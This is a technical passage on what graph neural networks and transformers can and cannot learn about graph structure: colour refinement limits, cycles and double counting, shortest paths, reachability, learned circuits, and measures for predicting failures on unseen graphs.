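| MUTAG | 188 | 32.32% | 96.34% | 100% |
| NCI1 | 4,110 | 94.18% | 100% | 99.83% |
| NCI109 | 4,127 | 94.91% | 100% | 99.88% |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 100% | 100% | 99.73% |
| IMDB-B | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 88.60% |
| IMDB-M | 1,500 | 100% | 100% | 63.27% |

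In the last five rows, the limit on accuracy comes from exact copies of the same graph with different labels, since no deterministic classifier could label all the copies correctly. Only 19% of the graphs in IMDB-M are unique. In MUTAG, the molecules that graph networks cannot tell apart have matching labels, so they do not lower the limit.

Removing the atom labels makes the task only slightly harder. The highest possible accuracy after three rounds is then 96.81% for MUTAG and 99.42% for NCI1.

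The gap between trained networks and these ceilings was often larger than the gap between the ceilings and 100%. Zopf trained single-layer networks and measured how well they fitted the data. GIN reached 99.34% on NCI1, where the one-round ceiling is 99.54%. On NCI109, where the ceiling is 99.73%, GIN reached only 88.08% and GCN, another common design, reached 76.86%. Training caused far more of the error on NCI109 than the limit on expressivity did.

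*Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling* (2023) made similar measurements and gave examples of confused pairs from MUTAG. It also found that grouping the graphs by their colours after three rounds reveals almost nothing about their labels. Good results on such datasets are therefore weak evidence that a network can detect fine differences in structure.

Morris and colleagues built networks that pass messages between groups of nodes as well as single nodes, which lets them detect structures that colour refinement misses. Across twelve prediction tasks on QM9, a set of small molecules, these networks reduced the average error by 54.45%. The improvement doesn't show that standard networks were confusing molecules in QM9, because information about rings may be easier to learn when the network receives it directly. Zopf argues that such advantages probably have causes other than greater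 expressivity.

Zopf's percentages are also a poor guide to inputs outside the dataset. A graph counts as identifiable if no other graph in the same dataset has the same colours. Decalin is therefore identifiable in a dataset that lacks bicyclopentyl, but a network trained on that dataset would still treat bicyclopentyl as decalin if a user entered it. Someone looking for hidden failures could search for a different molecule with the same colours as each training molecule.

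### Labels, identifiers and positions

A single distinctive node can be enough to tell two graphs apart. If we replace one colour-2 carbon with nitrogen in both decalin and bicyclopentyl, each atom's colour can then encode its distance from the nitrogen, because information about the nitrogen travels one bond per round.

| Distance from the nitrogen | Atoms in decalin | Atoms in bicyclopentyl |
|---|---|---|
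| 1 bond | 2 | 2 |
| 2 bonds | 3 | 3 |
| 3 bonds | 3 | 2 |
| 4 bonds | 1 | 2 |

The counts differ, so colour refinement separates the molecules. Most real graphs contain irregularities like this, which helps explain why the limit rarely matters.

Random numbers can serve as the unique identifiers that remove the limit, although the output then varies slightly from run to run. But identifiers don't make the computation cheap. *What graph neural networks cannot learn* (2019) considers networks with n nodes and states of width w. It proves that on some graphs, estimating the length of the shortest cycle to within a factor of 1.5 requires a number of rounds that grows at least as fast as

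√n / (w × log n) + the graph's diameter

Positions can also serve as identifiers, so the theorem doesn't cover KataGo or the maze networks, which can work out each point's position if they have enough layers.

### Solutions that exist but training does not find

The theorem shows which functions are impossible, but it does not guarantee that each of the others has a single network that computes it on graphs of every size. Many earlier proofs allow different weights for each size of graph. *Repetition Makes Perfect* (Rosenbluth and Grohe, 2025) proves a stronger result for recurrent graph networks, which repeat the same layer as often as needed. Suppose a computable function gives the same answer for nodes with the same colours in graphs of the same size. Then a recurrent network with fixed weights can compute it on graphs of every size, if its input includes the number of nodes. If the nodes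 also start with random values, such a network can, with high probability, compute any computable function of a connected graph.

Colour refinement therefore sets the exact limit on what these networks can do. If a recurrent network fails on a task within that limit, better weights exist, and the failure is due to the training or the number of rounds allowed. A network with a fixed number of layers may also fail because information from distant nodes never arrives.

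D'Inverno, Brugiapaglia and Ravanelli (2025), in *Generalization limits of Graph Neural Networks in identity effects learning*, trained graph networks to determine whether two cycles connected by a single edge were equally long. The carbon skeleton of bicyclopentyl is such a graph, with two cycles of five atoms. The two nodes joined by the connecting edge are the only ones with three neighbours. D'Inverno and colleagues proved that colour refinement gives these two nodes the same colour exactly when the cycles have equal lengths, so a graph network can solve the task.

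This proof depends on which graphs can appear in the task. Decalin is not part of the task because its two cycles share an edge. If the task included decalin and gave it a different label from bicyclopentyl, no standard network could classify both correctly.

D'Inverno and colleagues trained two designs on cycles of three to eight nodes, with 25 runs for each setting. One summed the final states of all nodes. The other compared only the two connecting nodes, as in the proof. When they left every graph containing a cycle of one length, such as seven, out of training and tested on those graphs, the comparing design was always correct, while the summing design made some mistakes.

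The comparing design classified every graph correctly when the longest test cycle had nine nodes, one more than in training. When the test included cycles of ten or eleven nodes, it misclassified many graphs in which both cycles had at least eight nodes. In these experiments the summing design had trouble even with its training graphs. Given enough rounds, colour refinement itself made no mistakes on graphs with cycles up to the longest length in the dataset.

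The expressivity theorem predicts none of these errors, because it permits a correct solution. D'Inverno and colleagues suggest that the states may have been too small or that training may have failed to find good weights. The errors on long cycles resemble the failures that Wu's explanation predicts for large rings in Go. But here the training data contained many cycles, and the comparing design made errors only on cycles longer than those in training. Including cycles in the training data was therefore not enough to teach it a rule that worked for every length.

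## Reachability and shortest paths, where cycles should do no harm

A graph network can fail on long cycles even when suitable weights exist. We can test whether double counting is the cause by using tasks that rule it out, such as reachability (whether a path joins two nodes) and shortest paths (the length of the shortest route from a source). Each node can merge its neighbours' answers by logical OR for reachability and by taking the minimum for shortest paths. Both operations are idempotent, so a message that comes back round a loop changes nothing. If a network still fails, the theory of message passing suggests that it ran too few rounds for the information to arrive or that its training data favoured a different rule.

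### Bellman-Ford on a ring of five

The Bellman-Ford algorithm computes shortest distances by message passing. The source starts at 0 and every other node at infinity. In round t, each node v keeps its old distance or takes a shorter one from a neighbour:

d(v, t) = the minimum of d(v, t − 1) and d(u, t − 1) + length(u, v), over every neighbour u of v

Suppose S, A, B, C and D form a ring in that order, and S is the source. The edge between D and S has length 6 and the other four have length 1.

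| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 1 | ∞ | ∞ | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Messages about S reach C from both sides, first with a distance of 7 and then with 3, and C keeps the smaller number. S also receives messages about itself. The message from A gives a route of length 2, which is longer than 0, so S keeps 0. Nothing changes after round 4, however long the algorithm runs.

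Removing the edge between D and S turns the ring into a line without changing the four correct distances. After three rounds, D's computed distance is wrong in both graphs (6 in the ring and infinity in the line), and after four rounds it is correct in both. Whether the algorithm fails therefore depends on the number of rounds, not on the cycle.

This depends on non-negative edge lengths. If a cycle had negative total length, each trip around it would lower the distances, and they would never converge.

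### How far a transformer can reach

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes, with an 8% chance of an edge between any two. The transformers had to decide whether a path joined each pair of nodes. They got almost all new random graphs of the same kind completely right. On graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, or two separate groups of ten nodes with every possible edge inside each group, they got almost none completely right. Searching over training settings and extra layers did not help.

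Loops do not explain these failures, because the chains contain none and the dense groups are full of them. Ye and colleagues showed that a lack of layers doesn't explain the failures either, using a simplified transformer that is easier to analyse. In each layer, a node copies the information stored at other nodes whose information overlaps with its own. If every node stores information about nodes up to d steps away, nodes up to 2d steps apart overlap, and copying extends a node's reach to 3d steps. Each layer therefore triples the reach, from 1 step to 3, then 9, then 27, whereas each layer of standard message passing adds only one step.

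The simplified network can decide connectivity by counting walks. Let A be a table with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, and a 1 for each node with itself. The entries of Aᵏ then count the walks of k steps between each pair, including walks that pause at a node. With suitable weights, L layers compute

score = a weighted sum of I, A, A², and so on up to A to the power 3^L, with only positive weights

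where I is the table that joins each node only to itself. Two nodes are connected if their score is above zero.

This method adds up messages, so it double-counts on loops. In a line of three nodes, one two-step walk joins the two ends. Closing the line into a triangle raises that count to three. But the network only has to detect whether the count is above zero, and it is in both graphs. Double-counting is harmless when the answer doesn't depend on the size of the total.

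Ye and colleagues proved that L layers are enough for every graph with a diameter of at most 3^L (for a disconnected graph, the largest diameter of any piece). They also proved that every L-layer network without negative weights fails on some graph with a diameter of 3^L + 1. The trained networks matched this limit, even though their weights could be negative. Networks with two and three layers were more than 99% accurate for nodes up to 9 and 27 steps apart, respectively, but were unreliable beyond that. An ordinary two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9.

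The ends of a ten-node chain are nine steps apart, so two layers could have solved the chains, but training produced a different rule.

### A rule based on node degrees

A node's degree is its number of neighbours. In the random training graphs, the average degree is about 1.5, and most nodes with several neighbours belong to the same large connected component. A neural network can therefore often predict correctly that two high-degree nodes are connected, without searching for a path.

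Two small graphs show how this goes wrong. The first consists of the lines A–B–C and D–E–F. The second swaps C and F, giving A–B–F and D–E–C. Every node has the same degree in both.

| Pair | Product of degrees | First graph | Second graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1 | Connected | Not connected |
| A and F | 1 | Not connected | Connected |
| B and E | 4 | Not connected | Not connected |

Neither graph has a loop, but a rule that uses only degrees must give the same answer for the pair A and C in both, so it is wrong in one of them. It will also assign its highest confidence to the pair B and E, which are not connected in either graph.

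Ye and colleagues proved that if the simplified network treats all nodes alike and has no negative weights, its weights split into two parts. The first part passes information along edges and computes the powers of A. The second adds a score based on node degrees, regardless of which nodes share an edge. Training determines how much the network relies on each.

The training data contains three kinds of node pairs, and each affects the degree part differently. For connected nodes within reach, the first part already gives a high score, which leaves little to correct. For unconnected nodes, the first part correctly gives zero and any positive score comes from the degree part, so training weakens the degree part. For connected nodes that are out of reach, the first part wrongly gives zero and only the degree part can raise the score, so training strengthens the degree part.

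The error measure in the proof gives these distant pairs a lot of influence. If p is the network's stated probability that two nodes are connected, the pressure on the score is

for an unconnected pair: α downwards

for a connected pair: α × (1/p − 1) upwards

where α is a fixed positive number. At p = 0.01, a connected pair pushes its score up 99 times as hard as an unconnected pair pushes its score down.

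Both parts grow early in training, when there are many easy pairs to learn. After that, the degree part shrinks to zero if graphs within reach dominate the data, and grows if too many connected pairs are out of reach. So Ye and colleagues trained only on graphs with diameters within the network's limit. In a simplified one-layer network, the degree part almost disappeared. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained on graphs with diameters up to 9 solved the two chains and also did better on the two dense groups.

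They observed the failures before explaining them, but then used the explanation to predict which change to the training data would help. The prediction held for ordinary transformers, which the proof does not cover. The remedy is also unusual, because removing the hardest graphs from the training data improved the network, whereas KataGo's developers added examples of the positions that KataGo misjudged.

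The remedy can fail if the training graphs' diameters are too small. A one-layer network can connect nodes up to three steps apart, but it failed on longer chains when its training graphs had diameters of at most 2. Including a small share of graphs beyond the three-step limit did no harm.

### Graphs that a network has to memorise

Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs But Not Others*, gave transformers a different reachability task. Each network was trained on a single directed graph of 50 to 800 nodes. Given only the names of two nodes, it had to decide whether a path led from the first to the second. It learned from pairs with known answers and never received a list of edges.

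The networks did well on grids with few dimensions. In a two-dimensional grid, each node has two coordinates and every edge increases one of them by 1. There is a path from (1, 1) to (3, 2) because neither coordinate falls, but none from (3, 1) to (1, 2). A network that computes the coordinates can determine whether a path exists between any two nodes by comparing them. Grids with more dimensions were harder, and so were graphs made of many separate chains. Larger networks did better on grids but did not improve as much on chains.

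If loops were the problem, we would expect the opposite result, because a grid has many squares that give two routes to the same node, while separate chains never have more than one route between two nodes.

Roy and Saparov suggest that separate chains are harder because they are difficult to represent with few coordinates. They are right that one coordinate is not enough, but two are enough for any number of chains. For A → B → C and D → E → F, we can use A (1, 4), B (2, 5), C (3, 6), D (4, 1), E (5, 2) and F (6, 3). Both coordinates rise along each chain, and one of them falls whenever we move to the other chain. So a simple representation exists, but the networks had trouble learning it.

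This experiment shows that the difficulty of a reachability task can depend on which patterns are easy to learn during training. Each network saw only one graph, so the experiment didn't test how a transformer would process a loop in a new graph.

### One long cycle or two shorter ones

Cycles can make reachability harder to learn even when they cause no double counting. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) gave transformers a shuffled list of edges that formed either one cycle of 2n nodes or two separate cycles of n nodes. The transformers had to predict whether two chosen nodes were connected. When there was only one cycle, the two nodes were always on opposite sides of it.

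The cycle task was chosen because random graphs had allowed a shortcut. On graphs with 24 nodes and 24 random edges, a transformer reached more than 80% accuracy after about 2,000 training steps, but further tests suggested that it was relying on node degrees. Degrees are useless in the cycle task because every node has degree 2.

No small set of edges helps either. For n = 3, the graph is either a ring of six or two triangles. The table shows how often some patterns occur when we pick two or three of the six edges.

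| Pattern | Ring of six | Two triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Two edges that share a node | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Two edges that share no node | 9 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Three edges that form an unbroken line | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Three edges that form a triangle | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Any two edges look the same in both cases, and the node names don't help because they are random. In general, any n − 1 edges have the same distribution in both cases, because they are too few to close a short cycle or to join the chosen nodes. Some sets of n edges can distinguish the cases, but these are rare when n is large. In a ring of 14 nodes, for example, only 14 of the 3,432 sets of seven edges form an unbroken line.

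Abbe and colleagues define a task's globality as the smallest number of input symbols that gives a useful clue to the answer when the network also knows how often each symbol occurs. They propose that transformers can learn a task efficiently only if its globality stays constant as the input grows. The cycle task has a globality of at least n.

Training becomes harder because it improves a network step by step. A network that uses only a few edges does no better than guessing, and using one more edge does not help, so training has little to guide it towards a solution. In experiments with networks of 10, 25 and 85 million parameters, training time grew roughly exponentially with n. The smallest network had not learned the task for n = 7 after 100,000 steps, or about 51 million examples.

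For a variant in which the graph is either one long cycle or three shorter ones, Abbe and colleagues proved, under technical assumptions, that gradient descent does not do noticeably better than guessing when n is large and both network size and amount of training are at most polynomial in n. The limit is on training, since transformers with enough layers can represent the solution. The expressivity bound from colour refinement does not apply because the nodes have names.

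Cycles make this task harder because they have no ends to count. If we cut each cycle at one point, the single long cycle would become a line with two ends, and the two shorter cycles would become two lines with four ends in total. A network could then tell the cases apart by counting the nodes that appear only once in the list of edges. So cycles can make a reachability task harder even though repeated messages do no harm here, as the theory of double counting predicts.

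### Writing down the steps

The task becomes much easier if the network can work in stages. It can start from one of the two nodes and write down each successive node on the cycle until it reaches the other chosen node or returns to the start. Each step requires only the edge to the next node. Abbe and colleagues found that transformers could learn such tasks if the training examples included useful intermediate steps. Extra room to write did not help when the training gave no guidance on what to write there.

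Later work proves that networks can learn a complete search procedure. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies depth-first search, which follows one route as far as it can, then backtracks and tries another. On a tree, a search that always moves forward eventually reaches an end. On a directed graph, it may enter a cycle, such as A → B → C → A, and repeat it forever, so it has to remember which nodes it has visited. This problem differs from double counting because minimum and OR do not determine where the search goes next.

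Ma and Sojoudi proved that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search from carefully chosen training examples, and that the learned procedure works on graphs it has not seen. The network writes down each node it visits, which gives it the memory it needs. The size of a one-layer network would have to grow with the square of the number of nodes on dense graphs, while the size of a two-layer network has to grow only slightly faster than linearly. Size here means how much information a layer can deliver to one position. More layers let the network look ahead before it moves, and the distance it can check grows exponentially with the number of layers.

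These results do not contradict the limit that Abbe and colleagues proved, because the training examples show the search one step at a time. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves that graph networks can learn to execute several algorithms exactly, including depth-first search and Bellman-Ford. Its networks use node identifiers, and the number of bits in an identifier limits the size of the graph.

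### Learning shortest paths from graphs without loops

The maze networks learned only from loop-free mazes and failed on mazes with loops. For shortest distances, however, a network can learn from loop-free graphs and still be correct on every graph. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* for graph networks that merge messages by taking the minimum.

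The simplest example is a network with five parameters that performs one round of Bellman-Ford. It multiplies each neighbour's distance by one parameter and the edge length by another, adds the two products and a third parameter, and takes the minimum over neighbours. It then multiplies the result by the fourth parameter and adds the fifth. For the round to be correct, the overall multipliers on distance and edge length must both be 1, and the overall shift must be 0.

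Eight training graphs, each a path with one or two edges, are enough to determine these values. If the network multiplied edge lengths by 1.1, for example, its training error would include an error of 1 on an edge of length 10. The network needs to learn nothing more for larger graphs, because every node applies the same calculation and the minimum works for any number of neighbours. Nerem and colleagues proved that if the error at every node of the training graphs is below ε/20, the result on any graph differs from the correct distance by at most ε times that distance, plus ε.

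Larger networks have more ways to fit the training graphs, so the main theorem is about training with a penalty on every nonzero weight. Nerem and colleagues calculated the smallest number of nonzero weights that can fit a particular small training set, and showed that Bellman-Ford needs exactly that many. A network that gets close enough to the minimum penalised error must therefore carry out Bellman-Ford, with an error that shrinks as the penalised error approaches that minimum.

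In the experiments, they used a related penalty on the total size of the weights, which is easier to optimise. They trained a two-layer network on two rounds of Bellman-Ford, then tested it on 200 graphs that included rings of three and four nodes, random graphs, and complete graphs of up to 200 nodes. The average relative error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. They also ran the same network on larger random graphs, once for two rounds or three times for six.

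| Rounds and training | Error at 100 nodes | Error at 500 nodes | Error at 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds, no penalty | 0.0202 | 0.0242 | 0.0183 |
| Two rounds, with penalty | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |
| Six rounds, no penalty | 0.0617 | 0.0881 | 0.0951 |
| Six rounds, with penalty | 0.0022 | 0.0029 | 0.0041 |

More nodes hardly affected the error. More rounds did, but only without the penalty, because small mistakes in each run then built up.

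Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, reduced the training set for K rounds of Bellman-Ford to K + 1 path graphs. They also replaced the count of nonzero weights with a penalty that ordinary training can minimise. If the trained network's penalised error is within ε of the lowest possible, where ε is less than ½, its answer for a distance x is off by at most ε(x + 1) on any graph, including graphs with cycles, even though the training graphs have none.

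Two differences from the mazes help explain this. The maze networks had to mark the squares on the route, which is possible on a tree without comparing lengths. The shortest-path networks had to output distances, so a rule like dead-end filling would not have fitted their training data. The minimum was also built into their design, so these results don't show that a network would choose an idempotent operation if it had to find one itself.

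The guarantees also have conditions:

- The input must mark the source. Without a mark, the expressivity bound from colour refinement makes the task impossible. In the tests by Wittig and colleagues on random graphs with 64 nodes, a standard network scored 0.97 and one that could use the mark scored about 0.003, where lower is better.
- K rounds find only routes with at most K edges. Longer routes require the user to run the network again.
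- Training must actually reach a low enough penalised error, and neither proof guarantees that gradient descent will do so.
- In the version with K + 1 paths, the edge lengths in the training set and the strength of the penalty grow exponentially with K.

Wittig and colleagues also give a broader theorem for networks that merge messages by minimum, maximum, average or a scaled sum. It guarantees good answers for graphs of any size if the network has a low penalised error on a finite set of examples that comes close to every possible input, and if small changes to the input can change the output only by a limited amount. The theorem does not cover an ordinary sum, because a node can have any number of neighbours and so no finite set of examples comes close to every possible total. This does not prove that summing networks fail. For most algorithms, the theorem also gives no practical way to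 find the examples.

### Circuits inside trained networks

These proofs predict the internal structure of a trained network, and *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) checked this prediction. MINAR is a tool for finding circuits, the small sets of connections in a network that produce a particular behaviour. It scores each connection by estimating how much the output would change if the input were corrupted, then builds complete routes from input to output through the highest-scoring connections.

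He and colleagues trained a network on two rounds of Bellman-Ford, in the same way as Nerem and colleagues. Of its 18,240 connections, MINAR selected ten, the minimum that the theory had predicted. The ten connections alone had a test error of 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578. When the researchers removed them, the error rose to more than 21,000. In this case, the circuit matches the textbook algorithm.

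They then trained a network to report reachability as well as distance. It reached 100% accuracy on a test set that included much larger graphs than those in training. MINAR found a circuit of 11 connections that contained no separate method for reachability. The network calculated its answer from its internal value x for the distance:

reachability score = 2.6463 − 0.2927x

A positive score means "reachable", so the network classifies a node as reachable only if x is below about 9. This usually works because nodes that no message has reached keep their starting distance of 1,000.

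We can use this formula to construct inputs on which the network should fail. If a very long edge joins a node to the source, the node is reachable in one step, but the network will classify it as unreachable when x is large enough. This failure needs only two nodes and one edge, so it doesn't require a cycle. He and colleagues identified the shortcut and noted that their large test set had missed it, but they did not report a test with such edges.

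The circuits were less clear in a larger network trained on seven graph tasks. Shortest-path and spanning-tree algorithms shared many connections, which shows that the network reused parts of its computation but not what the individual steps were.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) found an algorithm in transformers that had to choose the next step on a route to a goal in a directed acyclic graph. For each node, the network stored a set of nodes reachable from that node. Each layer merged some of these sets, so a node that could reach B also gained the nodes that B could reach. If every layer merged the largest sets available, the number of steps covered would double with each layer.

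Merging sets is idempotent, so the theory predicts that this algorithm would also work on graphs with directed cycles. But Saparov and colleagues neither trained nor tested the networks on such graphs, and a network can depend on a feature of its training data that the algorithm doesn't need, as DT-Net's trouble with unfamiliar start cells shows.

The failures they did observe came from the training data and the size of the graphs. In simple random graphs, the goal is usually only one or two search steps away, and networks trained on them did badly when they had to search further. When the training examples covered all search depths equally, the networks were almost perfect. A network trained on depths of up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing deeper. Its circuits help explain this, because many of its merges did not use the largest sets available. With six layers, it could solve the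 training examples without using them. The circuits thus suggest which inputs will fail, but the researchers gave this explanation after seeing the failures.

Training also became less reliable as the graphs grew. Larger networks did not solve this problem, and neither did training them to write out a depth-first search.

*Spectral Journey* (2025) describes transformers that predict shortest paths by comparing distances between their internal representations of edges, rather than by searching step by step. The number of message-passing rounds would be a poor predictor of where such a network fails.

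High accuracy does not show which kind of algorithm a network has learned. Saldyt and Kambhampati compared hand-built and trained versions of both Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search, which explores all neighbours before moving further away. They found no strong relationship between a network's accuracy and how closely its internal steps matched the textbook algorithm. They did not use the mismatches to identify graphs on which the networks would fail.

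They also trained networks on depth-first search. The table shows average accuracy on graphs larger than those in training.

| Training | Breadth-first search | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| Standard examples with intermediate steps | 94.8% | 11.8% |
| Final answers only | 98.7% | 16.5% |

On graphs of the sizes used in training, breadth-first and depth-first search were both about 99% accurate. Breadth-first search can process many nodes at once, while depth-first search has to process them in order. To check whether longer sequences of steps explained the gap, Saldyt and Kambhampati made breadth-first search handle one neighbour at a time, and its accuracy was still 92.9%. Simpler intermediate steps did not help depth-first search, which remained at 11.7%. Both algorithms have to deal with loops, so loops alone cannot explain the gap.

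## Using the theory to search for hidden failures

In most of the cases so far, researchers found a failure first and then used the theory to explain it. To find failures nobody has seen, we could guess what the network computes, work out which inputs that method gets wrong, and test those first. Researchers have tried each of these steps on some network, but apparently nobody has carried out all of them on a network whose failure was still unknown. The example below is therefore a proposal that uses an invented network.

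### A network that adds up regions

The network receives a grid with some cells filled. Filled cells that touch along a side form a region. Every region is one cell wide and has 5 to 13 cells, each holding 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. At every filled cell, the network must output the sum of the values in that cell's region. It has twelve convolutional layers, and each layer passes information one cell further. Training minimises the mean absolute error on ten million regions, of which 1,000 are rings.

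**Guess the cheap local algorithm.** The network could pass running totals along the region, as in the earlier example of twelve stones:

total sent from cell i to cell j = value of i + the totals that i has received from its other neighbours

estimate at cell i = value of i + the totals that i has received from all its neighbours

Without a ring, no two cells of a region are more than twelve steps apart, so twelve layers give the exact total.

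**Derive where it disagrees with the task.** In a ring of twelve cells, the estimate after twelve layers is twice the ring's total plus the cell's own value. If every cell holds 1, this gives 25 instead of 12, as in the ring of stones. The error is much larger when two rings share a side:

```
1 1 1 1 1
1 . 1 . 1
1 1 1 1 1
```

This region has only one more cell, but the rule gives 79 at the centre instead of 13. Running totals branch wherever the rings meet, so the number of routes grows quickly. Double rings should therefore be among the first test inputs, even if none occurred in training.

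A short program can estimate how often such inputs occur in training by counting the loops in each region. A region with n cells and m pairs of touching cells has m − n + 1 independent loops, which is 0 for a tree, 1 for a ring and 2 for the double ring.

We can't predict from the frequency alone whether training will correct the error. Suppose the network is typically off by 0.05 on ordinary regions and by 13 on rings. Rings then add 0.0013 to the average error, or about 2.5% of the total, so correcting them would reduce it only slightly. If training minimised the squared error instead, rings would add 0.0169 and ordinary regions only 0.0025. Rings would then account for 87% of the total error, and training would probably eliminate the running-totals rule.

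**Build minimal pairs.** Removing a cell normally changes the total, but removing a cell that holds 0 does not:

```
0 1 1 1        . 1 1 1
1 . . 1        1 . . 1
1 . . 1        1 . . 1
1 1 1 1        1 1 1 1
```

The correct total is 11 on both grids, but only the left one contains a ring. We also need a control pair, such as a straight line with and without a 0 at its end. If the network's output changes there too, the ring may not be the cause.

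**Checking the size and direction of the errors**

The table shows what four possible rules would output at a cell holding 1. The last column uses a ring of the same shape with four 1s and eight 0s.

| Learned rule | Open ring, total 11 | Closed ring, total 11 | Closed ring, total 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct method | 11 | 11 | 4 |
| Running totals | 11 | 23 | 9 |
| Running totals with a limit of 20 | 11 | 20 | 9 |
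| A fixed guess of 12 for any ring | 11 | 12 | 12 |

The second ring is needed because the fixed guess is almost right on the first. The second ring also reveals double counting when a limit hides the exact figure of 23. Another test is to raise one cell's value in the closed ring by 1. Under the running-totals rule, the output at every other cell should then rise by 2.

If some channels seem to hold the running totals, we can test this by blocking them between two neighbouring cells, as proposed for Go. If they do hold the totals, the output should become 11 at every cell of the closed ring. In the open ring, blocking them after the fourth cell should give 4 on one side and 7 on the other.

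We could retrain the network after adding rectangular rings of eight and ten cells to the training data until they make up 1% of the regions. We would then test it only on other kinds of ring, such as square rings of twelve cells, rings around an L-shaped gap, rings with a tail, and double rings. A network that had learned a general method would get these right. If it had only learned to recognise the new training shapes, it would still output twice the total plus the cell's own value on the square rings.

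The closest existing work for each step comes from several different networks:

| Step | What researchers have tried |
|---|---|
| Guess the algorithm | Wu's explanation of KataGo's error, after the attack; the dead-end rule for maze networks, before the published tests on loops |
| Derive the failing inputs | Lists of trapping sets, made from a code's graph and its decoder |
| Estimate their frequency | Wu's rough estimate for large contested rings in Go |
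| Build minimal pairs | A few pairs of Go positions |
| Compare the errors | DT-Net's wrong answers matched against dead-end filling |
| Intervene inside the network | Leela Zero on ladders and a Sokoban network, but no network's errors on rings |
| Retrain and test on new kinds | KataGo against new ring attacks, without a controlled set of held-out rings |

### Ranking inputs by their unrolled trees

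The search above depends on a good guess about the algorithm. A less demanding approach is to measure how much an input's unrolled trees differ from those in the training data, and to treat the inputs that differ most as the riskiest.

*From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) describes each node by its d-pattern. The 0-pattern is the node's data. The d-pattern consists of the node's (d − 1)-pattern and the number of its neighbours with each (d − 1)-pattern. The d-pattern contains the same information as the node's colour after d rounds of colour refinement.

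Suppose a graph network with d layers can solve a task, and every test graph contains a d-pattern that never occurs in training. Yehudai and colleagues proved that some network with at most three more layers solves the training graphs perfectly but makes arbitrarily large errors on every test graph. They also proved a version for rare patterns, in tasks that require an answer at every node. For any small ε, let

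Δ(ε) = the largest share of test nodes covered by a set of patterns that covers less than ε of the training nodes

Some network is then wrong on less than a fraction ε of the training nodes but on a fraction Δ(ε) of the test nodes. In the invented example, cells in rings make up less than 0.1% of the training cells, and at a depth of twelve their patterns differ from those of any loop-free region. If a user enters only rings, Δ(0.001) is 1, so by the theorem a graph network can be almost perfect in training and wrong on every cell the user enters.

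These theorems show that bad weights exist, but they don't show that training produces them. To test whether it does, Yehudai and colleagues used a fixed network with random weights to label random graphs, then trained a second network of the same design to reproduce the labels. A perfect solution therefore existed for graphs of every size. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes. When the test graphs had more nodes but the same probability of an edge between any two, each node had more neighbours and the error grew. When the researchers lowered that probability to keep the number of neighbours constant, the network did much better on large graphs.

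Unfamiliar patterns predicted failures less reliably on real data. In each of seven datasets, the researchers trained networks on the smallest half of the graphs and tested them on the largest tenth. They measured how much the patterns differed between small and large graphs, from 0 (same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). In IMDB-B the difference was 0.99, and accuracy was 7.3 points lower on large graphs than on small ones. In the molecular dataset NCI1 the difference was only 0.16, but accuracy was 9.6 points lower.

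A d-pattern is either familiar or new, however small the change. Chuang and Jegelka (2022), in *Tree Mover's Distance*, replaced this with a graded measure. They first define a distance between two unrolled trees:

tree distance = difference between the roots' data + w × the lowest total cost of pairing up their branches

The cost of pairing two branches is again their tree distance, so the calculation repeats at each level down the trees. The number w sets how much weight deeper levels get. If one root has more branches than the other, blank branches with the value 0 make up the difference. The tree mover's distance between two graphs is the lowest total cost of pairing up the unrolled trees of all their nodes.

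We can calculate the distance between a twelve-node ring and a twelve-node line by hand if every node holds 1, w is 1 and the trees have three levels. Compared with a ring node's tree, the tree for each end of the line lacks a branch of three nodes, and the tree for each node next to an end lacks one node. The distance is therefore 2 × (3 + 1) = 8.

| Graph | Distance from a ring of twelve | Correct total at each node |
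|---|---|---|
| Ring of twelve | 0 | 12 |
| Line of twelve | 8 | 12 |
| Two separate rings of six | 0 | 6 |

The line appears different from the ring but has the same correct total, while the two smaller rings appear identical to the large one even though their total is different. A network trained on rings of six would certainly fail on the ring of twelve if it couldn't tell the nodes apart, yet the distance would indicate no risk.

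Chuang and Jegelka found that the measure predicted loss of accuracy fairly well across whole groups of graphs. They trained networks to predict whether chemicals cause cancer in one of four groups of rodents, then tested them on the other three. The correlation between distance and loss of accuracy was 0.712, compared with 0.489 for an earlier measure. When they sorted proteins into eight groups by size, the correlation was 0.97 for networks trained on the largest proteins and 0.83 for those trained on the smallest. However, each protein correlation comes from only seven comparisons, and distance and loss of accuracy may both grow with the difference in size. None of the three correlations shows that the measure can identify the individual graphs on which a network will fail.

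### What newer distances add

In *Covered Forest*, Vasileiou, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2024) developed a related measure, the forest distance, and used it to bound how far a network's average error on new graphs can differ from its training error. Earlier bounds treated any two distinguishable graphs as completely different. The new bounds depend on how many graphs are needed so that every other graph is close to at least one of them. If a few are enough, good results on the training data are more likely to carry over to new graphs.

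| Dataset | Measured difference in error | Limit if distinguishable graphs count as completely different | Limit from forest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.344 | 0.946 | 0.705 |
| NCI1 | 0.053 | 0.079 | 0.060 |
| MCF-7H | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
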